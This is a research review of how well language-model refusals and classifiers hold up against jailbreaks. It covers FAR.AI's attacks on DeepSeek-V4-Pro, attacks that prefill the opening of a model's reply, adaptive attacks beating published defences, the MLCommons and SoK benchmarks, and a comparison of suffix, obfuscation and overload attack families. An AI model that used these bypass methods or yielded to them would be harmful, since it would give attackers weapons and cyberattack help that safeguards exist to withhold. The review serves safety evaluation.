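Anyone can run an open-weight model without classifiers, so the model's own refusals are often the only safeguard. FAR.AI tested how well they hold up in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as described by Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*. Through DeepSeek's official service, the model refused every direct request for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The researchers then tried three simple attacks:

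| Attack | Success rate | Attacker's time |
|---|---|---|
| Published jailbreak for an older DeepSeek model, unchanged | 100% | About 15 minutes |
| Second attack | 99.6% | About 45 minutes |
| Third attack | 99.6% | About 150 minutes |

The success rates ranged from 98% to 100% across the subject areas. Struppek and colleagues call this the work of low-skill attackers, but they carried out the attacks themselves rather than having novices try them, so the label refers to how little skill the methods need. The post doesn't give the number of requests or explain how the researchers judged the replies. Only very large errors in judging would change the conclusion, though, because the model went from refusing everything to complying almost every time.

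The first attack is the most worrying because somebody had already posted it on social media as a jailbreak for DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on the new model. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so the jailbreak tax offered little protection. FAR.AI used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of the harmful requests for its leaderboard.

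DeepSeek could block the published jailbreak on its own service, but it can't change the copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

Six months later, FAR.AI found the same contrast in Kimi K3.1 Pro, another leading open-weight model. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests, but with up to 99.4% when they supplied the opening of its reply. Earlier work on small models had traced this weakness to safety training that mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. The Kimi result suggests that the weakness persists in much larger and newer models.

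### Static tests and adaptive attackers

The leaderboard excludes any attack that learns from the target's responses. A language model may rewrite a request once, but it may not try again after seeing a refusal. This rules out GCG, PAIR and most of the other strong attacks in the literature. Timm and colleagues left these methods out because a separate search for every combination and request would have cost too much. They expect these methods to work best on the models that resisted everything else.

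A static test measures how a defence D does against attacks from a fixed list. An adaptive attacker can look for the best attack in a much larger set A:

adaptive success rate = max over a in A of ASR(a, D)

This can't be lower than the success rate of any attack on the list, provided A includes the list. A static test therefore gives a lower limit on how vulnerable a system is. How far the true value lies above the limit depends on the defence. Developers can train on public jailbreaks, and a defence that has learned to recognise those may do very well on the test without being much harder to break.

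*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search and human testers, and got success rates above 90% against most of them. The human testers, more than 500 people in a contest with prizes, beat all the defences.

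These defences were mainly research ones, tested one at a time against attackers with large budgets. A company can combine several layers and suspend an account that sends thousands of suspicious messages. The 90% figure therefore doesn't carry over to Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. However, a success rate of zero on a static test was a very poor guide to what happened when attackers adapted, and that finding does carry over.

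*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated adaptive attack from the UK's AI Security Institute produced universal jailbreaks against classifiers deployed by both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Human experts have had similar success. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from around the time of GPT-5, Davies reported that the institute's team had found jailbreaks for every frontier model it tested, though the work was taking longer. According to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI's red team got past all of GPT-5's real-time safeguards, and OpenAI fixed the weakness before launch. These results make it unwise to conclude from 1,500 failed static attacks that Claude Fable 5 had no universal jailbreak in July 2026, though they don't show that it had one.

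Expert time may be a better measure of security than the price of random attacks. In one example from *State of Jailbreaks*, a model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Davies attributes the difference to the work companies have done on a few subjects. This also limits what the leaderboard can show, because it covers only the kinds of misuse that developers guard against most carefully.

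### Newer models

Companies have since replaced most of the models on the July leaderboard. Gray Swan, the company run by GCG co-author Matt Fredrikson, tests new releases with private sets of jailbreaks in one or more turns, and collects attacks through public contests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt succeeds:

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
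|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These low rates are for single attempts, but an attacker can usually try more than once. If every attempt on a chemical request had the same independent chance of success, an attacker making 50 attempts would have a 51% chance of at least one success against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 95% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. In practice some requests are much harder than others, so the real figures are probably lower. One success also falls far short of a universal jailbreak, and the two kinds of result can't be compared directly. Google's newest model still seems easier to jailbreak than OpenAI's.

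In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, where people could adapt their attacks, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. At least one attempt succeeded against each of the 24 models.

An outside test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows how much a system may depend on its classifiers. OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions of the model before its release in November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that an early version with the biology classifiers switched off rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, while versions with the full production safeguards refused all of them. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in that test even without the classifiers.

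These requests used no jailbreak, so the early model's own safety training had failed on that subject. The classifiers compensated fully for this failure, so a test of the finished product would not have found it. If OpenAI had released that version, anyone who got past the classifiers would have met almost no resistance from the model on that subject.

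## The three families compared

Success rates from separate papers can't show which family of jailbreak works best, because each paper uses its own models, requests, judge and number of attempts. Two recent projects removed some of these differences by running many attacks under a single protocol, but neither tested information overload properly.

### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons, a consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, published *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* in October 2026. Its researchers tested eight open-weight models with 264 harmful requests in 11 subject areas, from weapons to defamation, sending them both in plain words and disguised by jailbreaks. They ran 12 known attacks but left one out of the scores because of a problem with the judge. Every attack was a single text prompt, and none changed after a refusal.

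The benchmark's main measure is the resilience gap:

resilience gap = unsafe replies under attack (%) − unsafe replies to plain requests (%)

If a model gives out a forbidden bread recipe for 10% of plain requests and 25% of disguised ones, its gap is 15 percentage points. Subtracting the plain rate avoids crediting the attack with answers the model would have given anyway.

Across the eight models, unsafe replies rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 points. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, so the five larger ones must have averaged roughly zero. Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave unsafe replies less often under attack than on plain requests. Three small models are too few to establish an effect of size. One of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, was also used to generate an attack and choose the attacks' settings, which may have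 raised its gap.

A model could get a negative gap by recognising jailbreaks and refusing them, by failing to understand the disguised request, or by writing a disguised reply that the judge can't read. The benchmark doesn't distinguish between these. A model that refuses anything resembling a jailbreak would also refuse harmless questions in the same format, and MLCommons may test for this in a later version.

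Role play and templates worked best, drawing unsafe replies 35.7% of the time, followed by attacks that ask for the answer inside a fixed structure, at 32.8%. Encodings, direct orders to ignore the rules and small changes to the text drew unsafe replies between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time, barely more often than plain requests did. Outsiders can't sort the individual attacks into the three families because MLCommons keeps them secret to prevent developers from training on them.

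The attacks had the most effect on subjects that models usually refuse, because there were more refusals to overcome. Unsafe replies about violent crime rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, while those involving sexual content fell from 20.31% to 17.67%.

The judge, an ensemble of language models, is the benchmark's weakest part. On 859 replies with human labels, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Its false-alarm rate must be lower on the benchmark's own replies, because a judge with these error rates would flag at least 37.9% of any model's replies, and the benchmark reports only 18.65% as unsafe under attack. How much lower is unknown.

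This matters for the resilience gap because disguised replies are harder to judge than plain ones. If the judge makes more false alarms on disguised replies, some of the 7.57-point gap could come from the judge rather than the models. Human labels for a sample of the benchmark's plain and disguised replies would show how much.

### When a failed attack doesn't mean a safe model

Hong, Wu and colleagues ran a larger comparison for their survey *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, first released in 2025 and since revised. They tested 20 attacks and nine defences on 11 models, using 100 harmful requests and three judges. Six of the models were hosted, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, and five were small open ones. As in the MLCommons test, the attacks didn't extend over a conversation, but some could revise a prompt and try again.

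The researchers compared each model's reply to a plain request with its reply to the same request under attack. For the 16 attacks that need only text access, the averages without any defence were:

| | Hosted models | Small open models |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies to plain requests | 10.3% | 36.0% |
| Safe reply became harmful under attack | 20.4% | 21.2% |
| Harmful reply became safe under attack | 4.2% | 20.3% |
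| Harmful replies under attack | 26.5% | 36.8% |

The attacks turned safe replies into harmful ones about equally often in both groups. On the small models, they also turned harmful replies into safe ones almost as often, so the overall rate barely changed. Hong and colleagues attribute this mainly to models that couldn't follow the transformed request. A small model might answer the plain bread question but write nonsense when it is in a cipher, so the attack fails.

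Ministral-8B is an extreme case. Its resilience gap would be about −30 points, even though it gave harmful replies to 55.2% of harmful requests made plainly, because that rate fell to 24.8% under attack.

Failure to understand is probably only part of the explanation. Persuasive rewording turned 27.8% of the small models' replies from harmful to safe, about as many as translation did (27.3%), yet it leaves the request in ordinary prose that a small model should be able to read. The rewording may have changed the question or made it sound more suspicious.

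### Why the rankings are unstable

Hong and colleagues also grouped the attacks into categories and found that a single attack could determine which category ranked first. On the hosted models with defences in place, attacks that transform the prompt led by 2.3 points. Without CodeChameleon, which encrypts the request and has the model decode it, they trailed by 1.7 points. On the small open models, attacks that use another model to search for a prompt led by 3.9 points, but trailed by 2.0 points without the GPTFUZZER attack.

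Each of these categories had only five attacks, so its average depends heavily on which attacks the researchers happened to include. Suppose one category has success rates of 50%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 10%, and every attack in another reaches 15%. The first category has the higher average, 18% to 15%, but its average drops to 10% without its strongest attack.

An attack's settings can matter as much as its category. One rewording attack succeeded on 27% of requests to Qwen3-8B with one attacker model and 61% with another. The best attacker was Vicuna-13B, an old model that never refused to help, while GPT-5.2 refused 14% of the time. The four attacker models tested succeeded on different requests, so their combined success rate would have been 88%.

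GCG succeeded on only 8.2% of requests to the small open models, which had complied with 36% of the same requests in plain form. Adding the suffix therefore stopped most of the harmful replies that the plain requests had produced. The set-up may be partly responsible, since the platform recorded an average of 16.4 queries per request for GCG, while the original search ran for 500 steps with 512 candidates each. The platform doesn't count queries the same way for every method, so the gap in queries may be smaller than it looks.

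The main judge, GPT-4.1 mini, read only the model's reply, and the researchers haven't checked its verdicts against human labels. They also tested the HarmBench classifier, which marked between 3% and 18% of one attack's replies as harmful when it received the original request, but between 83% and 94% of the same replies when it received the full attack prompt. Two studies could therefore use the same judge on the same replies and report very different success rates if they gave it different prompts.

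The defence results need similar care because reducing harmful replies also reduced performance on harmless tasks. An output filter cut hosted models' harmful replies from 26.5% to 2.7%, but lowered their accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions by 60.6 points. By default, it blocks any reply without a refusal phrase, so it comes close to refusing everything. PRIME Guard, which handles prompts differently according to their apparent intent and risk, had a better trade-off on the small open models. It cut harmful replies from 37.9% to 6.9%, while lowering accuracy by 4.0 points on multiple-choice questions and by about 10 to 12 points on two instruction-following tests.

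### Why DeepSeek-V4-Pro looks robust in one test and fails in another

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's negative resilience gap is hard to square with FAR.AI's tests, in which Struppek and colleagues jailbroke the model on 98% to 100% of requests in every subject area. The two tests differ in almost every respect:

| | MLCommons | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 11 general attacks, with settings chosen on three older models | Three attacks, one of them made for DeepSeek-V3.2 |
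| What the attacker controls | The user's message | The user's message, plus the system prompt in two attacks and the start of the reply in one |
| Attempts | One reply per prompt | 15 to 150 minutes of work per attack; tries per request not given |
| Requests | 264 on 11 subjects | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism; number not given |
| Judge | Ensemble of models with measured errors | Not described |
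| Result reported | Average over all attacks | Separate rate for each attack |

The last row may explain much of the discrepancy. If one of the 11 MLCommons attacks worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro every time and the other ten never did, the average success rate would be 1/11, or 9.1%. If the model also gave unsafe replies to 11.08% of plain requests, as the average model in the benchmark did, its resilience gap would be about −2 points. It would look robust, although anyone who knew the right attack could jailbreak it every time.

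The choice of attacks matters too. FAR.AI reused a public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model, whereas MLCommons tries to avoid attacks tuned to the models it tests, so that it can compare developers fairly. An attacker, however, would look for a jailbreak that suits the target.

Extra access isn't the main reason for FAR.AI's results. Two of its attacks used the system prompt, but the public jailbreak used only the user's message and succeeded every time. Judge error is also unlikely to explain the difference. If the MLCommons judge missed 16.4% of unsafe replies, an attack that always worked would still have a measured success rate of about 84%.

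Differences between the requests probably contribute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused all of FAR.AI's plain requests, so every success there came from an attack. It must have answered some of MLCommons's plain requests unsafely, because its gap was negative. The MLCommons researchers had chosen requests that at least two of 12 models had answered unsafely. Their results also combine subjects such as weapons, where attacks had a large effect on the eight models overall, and sexual content, where attacks had none. MLCommons doesn't publish each model's results by subject, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro could have done much worse on weapons than its overall gap suggests.

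FAR.AI's result fits an earlier finding about DeepSeek. NIST, the US standards agency, found that an older model, DeepSeek R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro most likely resists many generic jailbreaks but has almost no defence against a few others. Running FAR.AI's public jailbreak on the 264 MLCommons requests, with the MLCommons judge, would test this directly.

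### The families side by side

Attacks are easier to compare by the computation they need than by their success rates. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) measured the computation needed to attack Llama 3.1 8B. One step of GCG took 3.3 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations, one step of PAIR took 9.7 × 10¹³, and generating one more 256-token reply took 3.8 × 10¹². A 500-step GCG run therefore uses as much computation as about 1,700 steps of PAIR or 43,000 extra replies. An attacker with limited computing power may do better by repeating a request than by optimising a suffix.

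Rewording the request also seems to work better against strong models than adding a suffix. In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025), PAIR, which rewrites the whole request, jailbroke GPT-4.1 in fewer rounds than an attack that changes only a suffix. The comparison is uneven, because PAIR made many more attempts in parallel.

Readable attacks are harder to filter out. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that fluent attacks succeeded about 74% of the time without a safeguard. Five of six safeguards made no clear difference to this rate, but a separate guard model cut it to 3%.

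The table combines these results with those from the earlier experiments on each family:

| | Adversarial suffixes | Semantic obfuscation | Information overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Weights to find a suffix, text access to use it | Text access | Text access; some attacks need a very long input or a reasoning model |
| Cost | High for each search, but low with a trained generator | Close to nothing for a fixed change of form; up to 90 prompts per request for PAIR | Low to moderate; long prompts and long reasoning cost more per attempt |
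| Readability | Usually gibberish | From fluent prose to ciphers | Usually readable, but dense or long |
| Transfer | Poor on recent hosted models | Often good, with large differences between developers | Promising, but with few tests on the newest models |
| Proposed mechanism | The suffix dominates attention at the start of the reply and weakens the refusal signal | Safety training doesn't cover the new form, or the framing competes with refusal | The model runs short of capacity, learns from examples, or loses the refusal signal during long reasoning |
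| Evidence for the mechanism | Strong, but only in small open models | Moderate; many experiments change mainly one feature, but few look inside the model | Weak for limited capacity, better for the other two |
| Defence that has worked best | Perplexity filters, which also block some harmless prompts | Guard models and safeguard classifiers; extra training against a known form | Warnings before and after the examples, for many-shot attacks; no single defence tested on the whole family |

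The entries on defences come mostly from static tests, so they show what stopped existing attacks.

Of the three families, adversarial suffixes have the strongest evidence about how they work, although they matter least against current hosted models. Researchers have looked inside models much less often to explain why persuasion, role play and dense prose work.

### What the families share

All three families face the same trade-off as ciphers, because the model must still be able to answer the altered request. They may also all weaken the model's refusal signal, as Coalson and Hong's six attacks and the long puzzles of Zhao and colleagues did. But the attacks seem to do this in different ways. In tests by Chua and colleagues, PAIR mainly hid the harm from the model, while role play left it visible. If that holds more widely, strengthening the refusal signal would help against role play but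 do less against a request that the model doesn't recognise as harmful.

### Where the categories blur

The most successful white-box attack in *SoK* is hard to place in one family. The survey lists it under optimised prefixes and suffixes, but it is an improved form of few-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with harmful examples as many-shot attacks do. It succeeded on 72.2% of requests to the small open models, compared with 8.2% for GCG, so counting it as a suffix attack would make suffixes look far stronger than they do from GCG's result alone.

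White-box attacks don't always produce gibberish either. AutoDAN has another model write prompts in ordinary language, then uses the target's token probabilities to choose among them. It reached 60.9% on the same models. Its prompts read like semantic obfuscation, but it needs white-box access, which groups it with the adversarial suffix attacks.

MLCommons assigns each attack, even a mixed one, to the one mechanism that seems dominant, so that no attack counts twice, while Hong and colleagues give an attack every label that fits. For example, a dense academic passage that asks how people once baked bread would go into one MLCommons category, and its success would count as evidence for that category alone. Under Hong and colleagues' method, the same success would count as evidence for the change of tense, the academic framing and the density, even if only one of them had made the model comply.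 Neither method can identify the cause without an experiment that removes one feature at a time.
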